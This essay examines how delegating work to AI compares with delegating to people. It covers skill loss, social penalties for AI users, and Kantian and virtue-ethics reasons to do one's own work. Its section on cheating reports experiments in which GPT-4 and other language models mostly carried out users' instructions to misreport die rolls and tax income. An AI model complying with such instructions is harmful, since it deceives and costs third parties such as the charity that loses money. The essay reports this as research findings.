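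Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory. Poets no longer needed to memorize whole epics, and most people today could not do it. But writing also made law, science and reliable history possible. Appiah finds that individual skill also declined while overall performance improved when sextants replaced sailors' detailed reading of the stars, and when calculators replaced slide rules.

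These examples mostly show that people lose skills when they use a new tool, and that the loss turned out to be worth it. In terms of the earlier formula, the argument is about how much a loss matters, not how much skill people lose with each delegated task. It also relies on selecting favourable cases. Appiah describes a less favourable one, a Boston bakery where Greek bakers once judged the bread by sight and smell, and their successors in the 1990s worked from a touch screen. The bread was still good, but those workers had lost one skill without gaining much of another.

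Calculators are a stronger precedent because researchers measured their effects. Voinea and colleagues cite four reviews of calculators and computers in mathematics teaching that found small to moderate benefits on average and no general loss of skill. Pupils who practised with calculators and took their tests without them gained little, but did no worse than other pupils. This is evidence that people can offload part of a task without becoming worse at it. One likely reason is that pupils still had to set up the problem and interpret the answer, and presumably did some arithmetic by hand. Someone who asks an AI to do an entire assignment gets none of that practice.

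The more hopeful part of the argument is that new skills replace the old ones. Appiah mentions a 2024 study in which programmers using an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it. But judging work takes some of the skill needed to do it, as the novices Ma and colleagues studied discovered. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had a similar worry, telling colleagues who relied on simulations, "The computer understands the answer, but I don't think you understand the answer."

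AI also differs from writing and calculators because it may take over the new skills people learn in place of the ones they delegate. Books could not write commentaries on themselves, so people had to learn how, but an AI can write code, review it and recommend whether to use it. Socrates's complaint that written words can't answer questions or adapt to the reader applies less to AI than to books, since a chatbot does both. Thamus's complaint that people would mistake access to knowledge for understanding applies to AI at least as well as it did to writing.

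### Is the helper part of one's mind?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from taking the helper away and seeing how people manage. The philosopher Andy Clark's view of the mind suggests this is the wrong test. In 1998, he and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the body. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their example of Inga and Otto, who both want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has dementia, looks up the address in a notebook that he uses for everything he needs to remember.

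Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto's notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They rely on a parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes, that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would clearly count as thinking inside the head. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this view to AI and argues that it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include things other than brains.

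On this view, testing Otto's memory without his notebook is like testing Inga's after disabling part of her brain. Someone who always drafts contracts with a dependable AI may have lost no skill, because the skill belongs to the person and the AI together. The same reasoning would apply to a dependable secretary, and Sabinus believed something similar about his slaves, so it doesn't favour AI or human helpers.

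The main objection, which You On AI Field Guide's *Andy Clark* calls the coupling-constitution objection, is that depending on something does not make it part of you. A cook may depend on the gas supply, but the gas supply isn't part of the cook's skill. Similarly, a lawyer could consult an AI every hour without the AI's legal reasoning becoming the lawyer's own. A defender of Clark can answer that brain cells also depend on one another, so the critic needs to explain why some connections make a single mind and others don't. Philosophers still disagree about this.

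Generative AI is a harder case than the notebook, even for people who accept the parity principle, because it produces material that its user has never seen, whereas Otto wrote the notebook and has already accepted what is in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for cases like this, which they place between creating something intentionally and extending one's mind into a tool. *Cognitive Debt*, a conference submission, mentions critics who speak of an "extracted mind" because they think AI copies people's cognitive skills and then replaces them.

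*Cognitive Debt* reports an example that Clark uses in reply. After AI systems developed new strategies for the board game Go, human players went beyond copying them and explored parts of the game they had neglected. This is good evidence that people can learn from AI, but weaker evidence about delegation, because Go players still have to choose their own moves in a match.

Even if Clark is right that the lawyer and the AI form a single thinking system, we would still want to know what the lawyer can do without the helper, because AI companies withdraw models, connections drop and human assistants resign. The unaided test measures this, but it doesn't measure how good the contracts are on an ordinary day, when the lawyer has help. A fair assessment of someone who will nearly always have the helper should therefore also test the two together.

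A study comparing delegation to people with delegation to AI should also test participants' judgement. According to *Cognitive Debt*, Clark wants people to practise "extended cognitive hygiene", which means evaluating what they let into their minds. Someone who has lost that skill can't tell a dependable helper from an undependable one. Ma and colleagues included a test of this kind, in which people had to improve a flawed plan and evaluate a flawed analysis without AI. Giving the same test to one group that had delegated to an analyst for a year and another that had delegated to an AI for a year would show whether either group had become worse at recognising bad work.

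## Social pressures on how much people delegate

Cortesoft suspected that people delegate more to AI than to staff because no moral or social pressure stops them from delegating everything to it. This assumes that asking a person for help has social drawbacks and that using AI has none. Research on asking for help largely supports the first assumption, but the second is too simple, because people tend to think less of someone who uses AI.

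### Asking a colleague

A programmer who asks a colleague about a bug interrupts the colleague's work, admits to being stuck and may have to return the favour. Ju and Aral (2026) argue in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that people in human teams limit how much they delegate because they think it unfair to give a teammate more than their share of the work, worry about overburdening them, and feel indebted for any help they get.

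Embarrassment also keeps people from asking for help. In *Why Didn't You Just Ask?*, Bohns and Flynn (2010) asked business students who had volunteered as peer advisers how many students would come to them for help that semester. The advisers expected 12.6 on average and got 7.6. Teaching assistants expected 17.8 and got 14.7. The students may have needed less help than the advisers thought, so Bohns and Flynn also ran an experiment in which 232 people considered situations where someone could ask for help. Those who imagined needing help thought a request was less likely (3.4 on a seven-point scale) than those who imagined being the helper (4.0). They also expected asking to feel more awkward. The more awkward people expected asking to be, the less likely they thought a request was, but the effort of asking seemed to make no difference.

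Bohns and Flynn cite a real case with higher stakes, a scheme in schools that let bullied pupils talk to another pupil who had volunteered to support them. Of the bullied pupils who used it, 87% found it useful, but only 7% to 9% ever did. The researchers who studied the scheme attributed the low use to fear of other pupils' contempt.

People also expect more refusals than they get. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) found that people underestimated how likely others were to agree to a direct request by as much as 50%. Bohns (formerly Lake) later reviewed experiments in which participants made requests of more than 14,000 strangers and underestimated agreement by 48% on average (*(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, 2016). The requests in this research have ranged from lending a phone to vandalising a library book, according to Zhao and Epley's *Surprisingly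 Happy to Have Helped*.

People who ask for help underestimate how likely others are to agree, and the usual explanation is that they overlook how awkward it is to refuse. Newark, Bohns and Flynn found in *A helping hand is hard at work* (2017) that people also underestimate how hard a helper will try, because they don't realise how guilty the helper would feel about doing too little. So people probably do more of their own work than they need to, which wastes time but gives them practice they would otherwise miss. Someone using a chatbot has no reason to fear that it will refuse or help grudgingly.

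### Giving work to staff

Most of these experiments involved favours, whereas executives pay their analysts to help. Some discomfort remains even with paid help, though payment should remove the feeling of owing a favour. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *The delegation dilemma* summarises five studies that Modupe Akinola, Ashley Martin and Katherine Phillips published in 2018. Women in these studies delegated less than men and had more negative associations with delegation. They also felt more guilt about overburdening subordinates and more fear of a backlash.

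Columbia Business School's *Enabling productive thinking* reports that researchers asked managers how often they delegated and ran a role-play in which people acting as managers could either hand over tasks or add them to an already full schedule. When women did delegate, they spent 33 seconds on average with the subordinate, compared with 54 seconds for men. Discomfort may therefore shorten the briefing as well as reduce the number of tasks people hand over. If so, its effect on skill is mixed, because explaining a task is part of the thinking a delegator still does.

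Participants who delegated did better than those who did not, so reluctance to delegate was a disadvantage. Women viewed delegation less negatively when reminded that subordinates learn from the tasks they receive. Delegating to an AI needs no such justification, because it doesn't take anyone away from other work or use up their free time.

Some subordinates think less of managers who delegate. The University at Buffalo's *Delegating effectively or avoiding responsibility?* describes research in which men were more likely than women to conclude that a manager who delegated was just being lazy. People who use AI are also accused of laziness.

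### Price and waiting time

Money and time also limit delegation. Suppose a manager values their time at a dollar a minute and has to write a summary that will take 20 minutes. A freelancer might charge $10, which is what Almog (2026) paid online workers for a half-hour job in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. If the manager also spends ten minutes explaining the task and five checking the result, delegating costs $25. Writing the summary takes only $20 of the manager's time, so the manager writes it. An AI might cost a few cents and need two minutes of instructions. With the same five minutes of checking, delegating to the AI costs about $7, so the manager delegates the summary.

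The choice of helper matters less for a 16-hour project. At the same rate, a freelancer would charge $320, and two hours of explaining and checking would cost the manager another $120. The $440 total is far less than the $960 of the manager's time it would save, so the manager would delegate the project to either helper. On these numbers, AI mainly adds small tasks to the ones people already delegate, and those small tasks may be most of the practice a busy manager has left.

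The example assumes that the AI's summary needs no more checking than the freelancer's. If the manager needed 20 minutes to check it, writing it would be quicker than delegating it.

Delay works in a similar way. If a colleague won't reply until tomorrow, the programmer with the bug can spend the afternoon trying to fix it, and may well succeed before the reply comes. An AI that answers in seconds removes that wait. It is still unclear how strongly price and delay limit delegation in practice. To find out, researchers would have to vary them while keeping the helper the same.

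### An experiment with human and AI partners

Price played no part in the decision to delegate in Ju and Aral's experiment, because participants paid nothing for either kind of partner. In October 2024, the researchers had 2,234 Americans create adverts for a think tank's annual report, randomly assigning 1,258 to work with an AI and 976 to work in human pairs. Partners had 40 minutes in a shared online workspace, where they could chat, write text, and choose or generate images. The AI, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advert. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had until the end.

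Compared with people in human pairs, people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and sent 56% more messages. The share of their messages that dealt with the task was 24% higher, while human pairs spent more of their messages building rapport and expressing feelings. One person in a human pair apologised for going to get coffee, while someone with an AI just asked for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. People with an AI also submitted 50% more adverts each. Independent raters preferred the text of these adverts but not the images, and the adverts were more alike.

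The researchers measured delegation as the share of the text, in characters, that a person's partner wrote. AI partners wrote 58% and human partners 50%, a relative difference of 17%. But the average in human pairs has to be 50%, however willing people are to delegate, because if one partner writes 70% of the text, the other writes 30%. The comparison therefore shows that people let an AI write somewhat more than half of the text, but not how much they hold back from delegating to a person.

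The AI's share of the characters also includes text that people never asked for, because the software prompted the AI every ten seconds to act or wait, and the AI wrote quickly. The share therefore doesn't measure only what people chose to delegate. The 73% fall in edits may be a better guide to lost practice, because it counts what people did themselves. However, people sent more messages, so they got more practice at giving instructions.

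Ju and Aral suggest that people delegate more readily to an AI because they have no relationship with it to protect. If so, people who mistook the AI for a person should have delegated less. They did, but the evidence was borderline, partly because almost 95% of those who said whether they thought it was an AI or a person had recognised the AI. The difference could also arise because people who are comfortable with AI are both better at spotting it and more willing to delegate to it.

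Another result suggests that how much people delegate also depends on how competent they find the AI. When people praised the AI's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise had no clear effect in human pairs. People seem to have found out what the AI could do and then let it do more, which could happen even without any social pressure against delegating to a person.

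The session ended with a survey about AI and the partner but did not test how well people could write an advert alone, so we don't know whether those with an AI learned less. The difference in text shares would not matter much by itself, since in the earlier model of practice and forgetting, doing 42% of the work instead of 50% lowers a person's settled skill only from 0.83 to 0.78. A fall in practice as large as the 73% fall in edits would matter more. Ju and Aral warn that teams could get worse at the tasks where AI is weak, such as choosing images, and recommend deliberate practice or taking turns at different tasks.

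### Asking AI instead of a colleague

Asking an AI a question increases the total amount someone delegates if they would otherwise have worked out the answer alone, but not if they would have asked a colleague. The research on embarrassment suggests that people now ask AI many questions they would once have kept to themselves, but this is a guess. Ju and Aral assigned people their partners, so their experiment can't show whom anyone would have asked.

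Dolan reported in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025) that Jessica Reif of Duke University was studying how AI affects who seeks advice from whom. A large company could provide good evidence by giving an AI to some teams several months before others, then comparing how many questions people in each group asked their colleagues and how many they asked in total. If questions to colleagues fell by as much as questions to the AI rose, the AI would be replacing human help rather than adding to it.

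### What people think of AI users

The social evaluation penalty is the lower opinion others form of a person for using AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested for it in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, through four experiments with more than 4,400 people. In one, about 1,200 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a coworker, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the employees in either of the other groups. The employee's age, gender and job made no difference.

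People expect this reaction. In another of the experiments, 497 participants imagined using either an AI or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using the AI thought they would look lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell others which tool they had used.

The penalty depends on who is judging and what the work is. When participants acted as hiring managers, those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users tended to prefer candidates who did. The penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalised emails. Reif told Dolan that the participants were giving first impressions of strangers, and that the penalty might be weaker among people who already work together.

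Other researchers have found similar penalties. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. Unlike Reif and her co-authors, Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women and older workers. Patients may react the same way. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, people rated family doctors who advertised their use of AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it.

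People disapprove most of using AI for personal tasks. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), with 3,935 British participants. Participants thought worst of people who used AI for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and were much less critical of people who used it to write code or plan a schedule. Using AI for a personal message made the sender seem less caring and less trustworthy, even if the sender had finished the message alone and disclosed using AI. Social pressure may therefore encourage people to keep practising apologies more than programming, although most of the worry about lost skill concerns professional work.

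### Fines and lower pay

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had participants count emojis in five grids. Some of them could look up the AI's answer, which was always correct. Everyone earned £1 for taking part and up to £1 more for right answers. Another 491 people then each had 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of participants who had got all five right. Each penny spent destroyed 5p of someone's bonus, and nobody gained from this.

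| Grids counted with AI | Bonus destroyed when judges knew the true number | Bonus destroyed when judges had only the person's word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Judges destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of participants who relied wholly on AI. That was 18% of those participants' total earnings, because judges could not touch the £1 fee. Destroying the money cost the average judge only about 7p. Judges also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, so disapproval of AI explains at most 26 of the 36 percentage points. Judges differed a lot, and at least half destroyed 20% or less of the bonus of someone who had used AI throughout.

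Claiming not to have used AI did little to protect a person's bonus. Judges destroyed slightly more of it when they had only the person's word than when they knew the person hadn't used AI, presumably because they suspected some people of lying. Nobody in the experiment got the answers from a friend, so we can't tell whether judges objected to AI in particular or to any bonus earned without effort.

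*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) compared help from AI with help from people. In one of its 11 experiments, participants imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advert. They offered $49 on average to a designer who worked alone, $35 to one who used AI and $54 to one who worked with another designer. Having two people to pay may explain the higher offer for the pair, but it doesn't explain the lower offer for the designer who used AI.

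The result also held with real money. Kim and colleagues asked people to divide a $1 bonus among four workers who had written social media posts. Participants gave a total of 35 cents to the two workers labelled as AI users and 65 cents to the other two, although the researchers had assigned the labels at random. In further experiments, participants thought AI users deserved less credit, which seemed to explain much of the lower pay. This effect was weaker when an employment contract fixed the size of the bonus.

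### Pressure from employers

Many employers want their staff to use AI. Acar and colleagues describe companies that concentrate on access, training and technical infrastructure but overlook how coworkers will react. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis of Indian job adverts in which jobs that required AI offered higher wages. A worker can therefore earn more in a job that requires AI but get less credit for work done with it. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants imagined that their employees' productivity had risen slightly. Among participants told that the rise was mainly due to AI tools they had provided to the employees, 52% said they would raise pay, compared with 79% of those who read nothing about AI.

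An employer can also pressure people to use AI without ordering them to. If people with an AI partner produce 50% more adverts, as they did in Ju and Aral's experiment, a manager could set targets that are hard to meet without one. Ju and Aral suggest that companies could use AI to increase output without hiring proportionally more people. An employee who wanted to write some adverts alone, to stay in practice, would then fall behind. Guilt about overburdening staff can make a manager delegate less to people, whereas an output target encourages employees to delegate more to AI.

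AI use at work has grown quickly despite the disapproval. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 39% of workers said they regularly used generative AI for work in 2024, up from 22% in 2023. Use has spread further since. The survey figures don't show how much work people delegate, or how many would use AI if nobody disapproved.

### Using AI less, or hiding it

Almog's experiment varied only whether an evaluator could see workers' use of AI. In July 2025 Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to sort images into categories. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist's ratings helped decide who would get a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for a randomly chosen group, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The workers knew what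 the specialist would see.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private and in 26.2% when the specialist judging them could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% because they rejected good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. They switched less often even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be next time with the same AI. Assuring workers that the specialist knew about their good record made no difference.

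The workers mainly feared that relying on AI would make them seem unsure of their own judgement. Almog offered to praise one quality of each worker's choice in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also mention how much they had used the AI. Their fear of being marked down was reasonable, because when some of them later rated one another, they marked down three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

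Disapproval can therefore reduce the use of AI itself, at least when the person who disapproves can see that use and controls future work. Use fell by about a seventh, but this did little to preserve practice. Every worker had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so those who ignored it had done almost the same work as those who followed it. A worker who can ask for the answer before trying can skip that work, and nobody has run the same experiment with a chatbot that does the whole task.

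People often seem to hide their use of AI when they can. Almog cites research in which people under-reported their use even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Kim and colleagues mention surveys in which employees were reluctant to admit to their managers that they had used AI for common tasks. People lose as much practice through hidden use as through open use. Hidden use may be worse for skill in the long run, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a trainee delegates every first draft has no reason to arrange practice without AI.

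How easily people can hide AI use depends on the tool. Almog notes that software can record every recommendation a worker accepts, whereas advice from a coworker in a meeting is hard to trace afterwards. But someone who uses a chatbot on their own phone may have no witness, while someone who asks a colleague for help can't hide it from that colleague. Social pressure therefore affects every request to a person, but it affects AI use only when people think someone might find out. It probably limits delegation to AI less than delegation to people, but it is not completely absent, contrary to cortesoft's description.

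Disapproval could sometimes increase delegation to AI. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) mentions research in which coworkers gave less help to colleagues who used AI. People who get less help from colleagues have more reason to rely on AI.

The penalty may also fade. Frequent AI users were kinder to other users in Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment, and in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, judges who regularly used AI increased their punishment less as a person's reliance on it rose. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI will say less about a person as the tools become standard. Few people think a minister is lazy for having a speechwriter, because most ministers have one. If AI use becomes that common, people who want to keep a skill will need their own reason to do the work themselves.

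## Moral reasons to do the work oneself

Social pressure to do one's own work depends on the chance of being found out, but a moral reason would apply even to someone who could delegate in secret. Such a reason might come from what people owe themselves, the helper, or those who depend on the result. If cortesoft is right that no moral pressure limits delegation to AI, these reasons must either not apply to delegating to AI or have no force at all.

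### Letting others think for us

In *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant defines enlightenment as emerging from "minority", the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from someone else. He blames people for their minority if they lack courage or resolve rather than intelligence. Minority is comfortable, he says, because someone who can pay "need not think". A book can understand for them, a spiritual adviser can have a conscience for them and a doctor can decide their diet.

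Kant's essay also describes something close to never-skilling. He imagines guardians who keep people in a walking cart, like toddlers, and warn them how dangerous it is to walk alone. A few falls would teach them to walk, but the warnings frighten them out of trying. Eventually they really can't use their own understanding, because nobody ever let them try.

Kant's list of helpers includes a book as well as two people, and he objects to all three for the same reason. His objection therefore applies equally to AI. Someone who accepts a chatbot's opinion on how to vote has done no more thinking than someone who accepts a priest's. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Kant*, explains that these people aren't thinking in Kant's strict sense because they hold a belief without appreciating the reasons for it. It also describes people who can reason for themselves but let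 someone else direct their thinking. A chatbot user who argues over every answer but always lets the AI decide what to discuss next might be an example.

Taken literally, Kant's complaint is far too broad. *Kant on Enlightenment* calls it too drastic about paid experts, since dividing up intellectual work is efficient, but finds more merit in his worries about conscience and critical judgement. A dietician may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but can't do the patient's soul-searching about a quarrel with a brother. Kant was also writing mainly about religion, where there is less reason to divide the work.

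Kant told a story about a scholar who was reading when a servant screamed that a room was on fire. The scholar replied that such things were his wife's concern. He was wrong to treat an emergency in his own home as something he didn't need to think about, even though his wife may well have been better at running the house and he didn't need to be good at putting out fires.

### A duty to develop one's talents

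Kant also thought that people have a duty to develop their abilities. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he says that the power to set goals distinguishes humans from animals. People should therefore make themselves capable of pursuing all sorts of goals, since they can't know which ones they will adopt. This duty is not based on self-interest, and *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* points out that looking after one's own long-term interests is not in itself virtuous. On Kant's view, even an executive who was certain never to need any skill again would have a reason to develop some.

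A common objection is that duties to oneself make no sense, because people should be able to release themselves from anything they owe themselves, just as a lender can cancel a debt. Kant can reply that the duty is to the humanity in each person, and that the person has no right to waive it. This reply will convince only those who accept much of Kant's moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself* notes that Kant's duties to oneself also include abstaining from extramarital sex, so even a reader who accepts the duty to develop one's talents may reject some of the others.

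A more practical objection is that nobody has to keep every skill. Someone who tried to stay in practice at law, plumbing, accountancy and the cello would probably be bad at most of them, and other people benefit when each person concentrates on a few. Kant's duty allows for this. *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* says that no principle fixes how far people must develop their abilities, and that differences in circumstances make the choice of which ones to develop largely arbitrary. An executive who gave up building spreadsheets and became a good negotiator has done nothing wrong. The duty permits delegating any particular report, whether to an analyst or to an AI, but it counts against someone who delegates everything and develops nothing with the time saved.

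Whether the helper is an AI or a person matters here mainly because it affects how much people delegate. Someone who lets an AI do all their writing, planning and analysis may have few skills left to develop at work. But they could still learn the cello, and Kant gives no reason to think professional skills matter more.

### What delegators owe their helpers

A manager who asks an assistant to rewrite a speech at midnight takes time the assistant could have spent asleep. Employers owe their staff reasonable hours and fair pay, and Kant holds that nobody may use another person merely as a means. His *Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* also includes a duty not to lead others into acts that may later trouble their conscience. A director who tells an accountant to hide a loss therefore wrongs the accountant as well as the shareholders.

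These duties have no counterpart with AI unless AI systems have interests of their own, in which case people might owe them something when giving them work. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, whether things could go well or badly for it, and what would count as evidence.

If AI systems have no interests, people can delegate to them without worrying about exploitation or overwork, as cortesoft's comment suggests. But these worries would have done little to restrain the executives in the original comparison. Someone rich enough to hire five assistants can pay them well, send them home at six and still delegate nearly everything. Such worries restrain a manager with one overworked junior much more.

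Duties to helpers are real moral reasons, but they protect a manager's skill only by accident, because they depend on the helper's circumstances and have little to do with what the manager needs to practise. If a junior is too busy to write a report, the manager writes it and gets some practice. But if the junior is bored and wants experience, a considerate manager hands the report over.

### Answering for the result

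A lawyer who gives a client a defective contract is responsible for it even if a junior or an AI drafted it. The client is entitled to reasonable care from the lawyer, who therefore has to make sure that the draft is sound. Recognising a sound draft requires some skill at drafting, which takes practice to keep. So the lawyer seems to owe it to clients to go on drafting some contracts.

The lawyer can take care without judging the draft directly, although the argument assumes otherwise. A hospital director who knows nothing about brain surgery can responsibly rely on a surgeon's training, past results and colleagues' reviews. People could rely on an AI's record in much the same way if someone competent had measured its performance on similar tasks. They would still need to know what the record covered and recognise cases outside it. That requires some knowledge of the subject, though usually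 less than doing the work.

Replacing a specialist with an AI can increase how much the delegator needs to know, because the delegator may bear more of the responsibility for the work. A human specialist shares that responsibility and has a reason to be careful, since they may lose a job, a licence or their reputation if the work goes badly. An AI can produce an explanation or an apology, but it has no career to lose. Its developer may bear some of the responsibility, and the rest falls on the people who chose to use it. For example, a small business owner who replaces an accountant with a chatbot saves the fee but no longer has an accountant to share the blame for mistakes.

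### Moral judgement as a skill

Answering for a decision also means judging whether it is right, which may take practice. A doctor who wants to be honest about bad news still has to decide whom to tell, when, and how much to say at once. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in arguing that people learn this kind of judgement by making such decisions repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone who already makes them well. Good intentions are not enough without good judgement, although people who have it can still behave badly.

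Vallor calls the loss of this ability moral deskilling. The main example is a soldier who supervises automated weapons and can veto an attack, but may have only a fraction of a second to do so, perhaps while overseeing dozens or hundreds of drones. Vallor argues that people are fit to overrule a decision only if they have made many similar decisions themselves. If machines make all these decisions, future supervisors will have no way to learn. Vallor thinks the loss would be regrettable even if the machines chose targets as well as people do. Many people similarly regret the loss of a craft even when a factory makes equally good products.

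Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that soldiers learn most of their morality outside combat. Vallor's example of moral skill in war is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his time in the Boy Scouts and the church. Few soldiers see enough combat to form moral habits from it alone. Hovd adds that if only combat could teach people to judge the conduct of war, elected civilians would be unfit to oversee an army. Hovd thinks a likelier danger is that new technology will change what military institutions can do.

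Hovd is probably right that a soldier at a screen doesn't forget that it is wrong to kill children. But other decisions, such as how much danger to civilians an attack can justify when the information is poor, depend more on experience, and ordinary life offers little practice at them. Vallor accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question, and neither philosopher reports a test of people's moral judgement before and after they delegated it.

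Delegating to people could have the same effect. A commander who always follows a legal adviser gets little practice at weighing an attack, and Vallor notes that rigid templates and decision trees can also replace moral reasoning. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, also argues that technology could improve moral skills. For example, an AI might point out considerations a soldier had missed, or compare the soldier's past decisions with the standards they were meant to meet. The soldier would still make the decision, as the students with good AI tutors still solved the problems.

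### Cheating through a machine

Experiments on dishonesty test the related worry that people behave worse when they can leave the details to a helper. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totaled 35, so someone who reported ten sixes could earn 60 cents instead of 35. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple computer program to report for them.

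| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit | About 15% |

The results were similar whether people had to use the program or could choose. The researchers argue that asking for profit feels less dishonest than ordering a machine to turn every two into a six. That is plausible, but the last row exaggerates how dishonest people were. The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings, maximum accuracy, as honest, so people who set it at random would have been classed as honest only 14% of the time.

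But random choices don't explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as possible when using the dial. If they had chosen at random, about one in seven would have done so.

The table compares delegating to a machine with acting alone, so it can't show whether machines encourage more cheating than human helpers do. A boss can also give an employee a vague goal, such as "make the numbers look good", but no one in these experiments set a dial for a human agent. In a later experiment, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask for more of it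 from the AI.

In an experiment about tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, knowing that 35% of what they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted an AI to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted a human agent to declare.

The helpers differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents often refused even though they could earn a bonus for complying.

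Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly complied. All four are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Compliance fell most when the user's instructions ended with a sentence that explicitly prohibited misreporting. General reminders about honesty reduced it less, and a dishonest user has no reason to add either.

An assistant who refuses to cheat protects the people who would have lost out and makes the delegator reconsider. A delegator whose helper never objects may therefore get less practice at moral judgement, though this is a guess, since Köbis and colleagues did not test whether anyone's judgement changed. More hopefully, after trying both kinds of delegation, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future.

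### Shifting the blame

People used other people to avoid responsibility long before AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested who gets blamed when someone delegates a decision. They put people in groups of four and had one member, the decider, choose between two ways to divide 20 points. The fair division gave everyone five points, while the unfair one gave nine each to the decider and a potential delegate and one each to the other two. The decider could also leave the choice to the delegate. One of the two people who stood to lose could then give up one point to take up to seven points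 away from the others.

When a delegate made the unfair choice, people punished mainly the delegate and hardly punished the decider who had handed over the choice. Deciders seem to have expected this, since they delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. Over ten rounds, the victims did not start punishing deciders more, and the deciders delegated more and more.

In another version, the decider could leave the choice to a computerised die that produced the unfair outcome 40% of the time. This shifted some blame away from the decider, but less than delegating to a person did. Delegating to an AI might also shift less blame than delegating to a person, but the comparison is weak because an AI resembles a die only in not being human. Using a go-between doesn't always reduce blame. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision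 and there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more.

These experiments measured whom people blamed, which may differ from who deserved blame. The deciders who delegated could have chosen the fair division themselves. Instead they risked the delegate choosing the unfair one, which would benefit them, so delegating doesn't seem to excuse them completely. They also exposed the delegate to punishment, which is a reason not to delegate unpleasant decisions to staff. That reason doesn't apply when people delegate to AI, but they still have a duty to those who lose out.

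### A diagnosis, a funeral speech and a tax return

A surgeon's main reason to stay good at diagnosis is that a patient may lose an organ if the diagnosis is wrong. But concern for the patient can also favour delegating. Suppose an AI gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right and a surgeon working alone gets 90. A duty to develop one's talents can't justify ignoring the AI to stay in practice, because five more patients in every hundred would get the wrong diagnosis.

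The surgeon could instead write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. The patient would benefit from both, and the surgeon would get practice and find out where the two disagreed. This would also work with a human colleague, although a considerate surgeon would not ask an exhausted junior doctor for a second opinion on every case. A radiologist who misreads a scan shares responsibility for the mistake, but if an AI misreads it, more of the responsibility falls on the surgeon and the hospital. That gives them more reason to keep someone who can check the AI's work.

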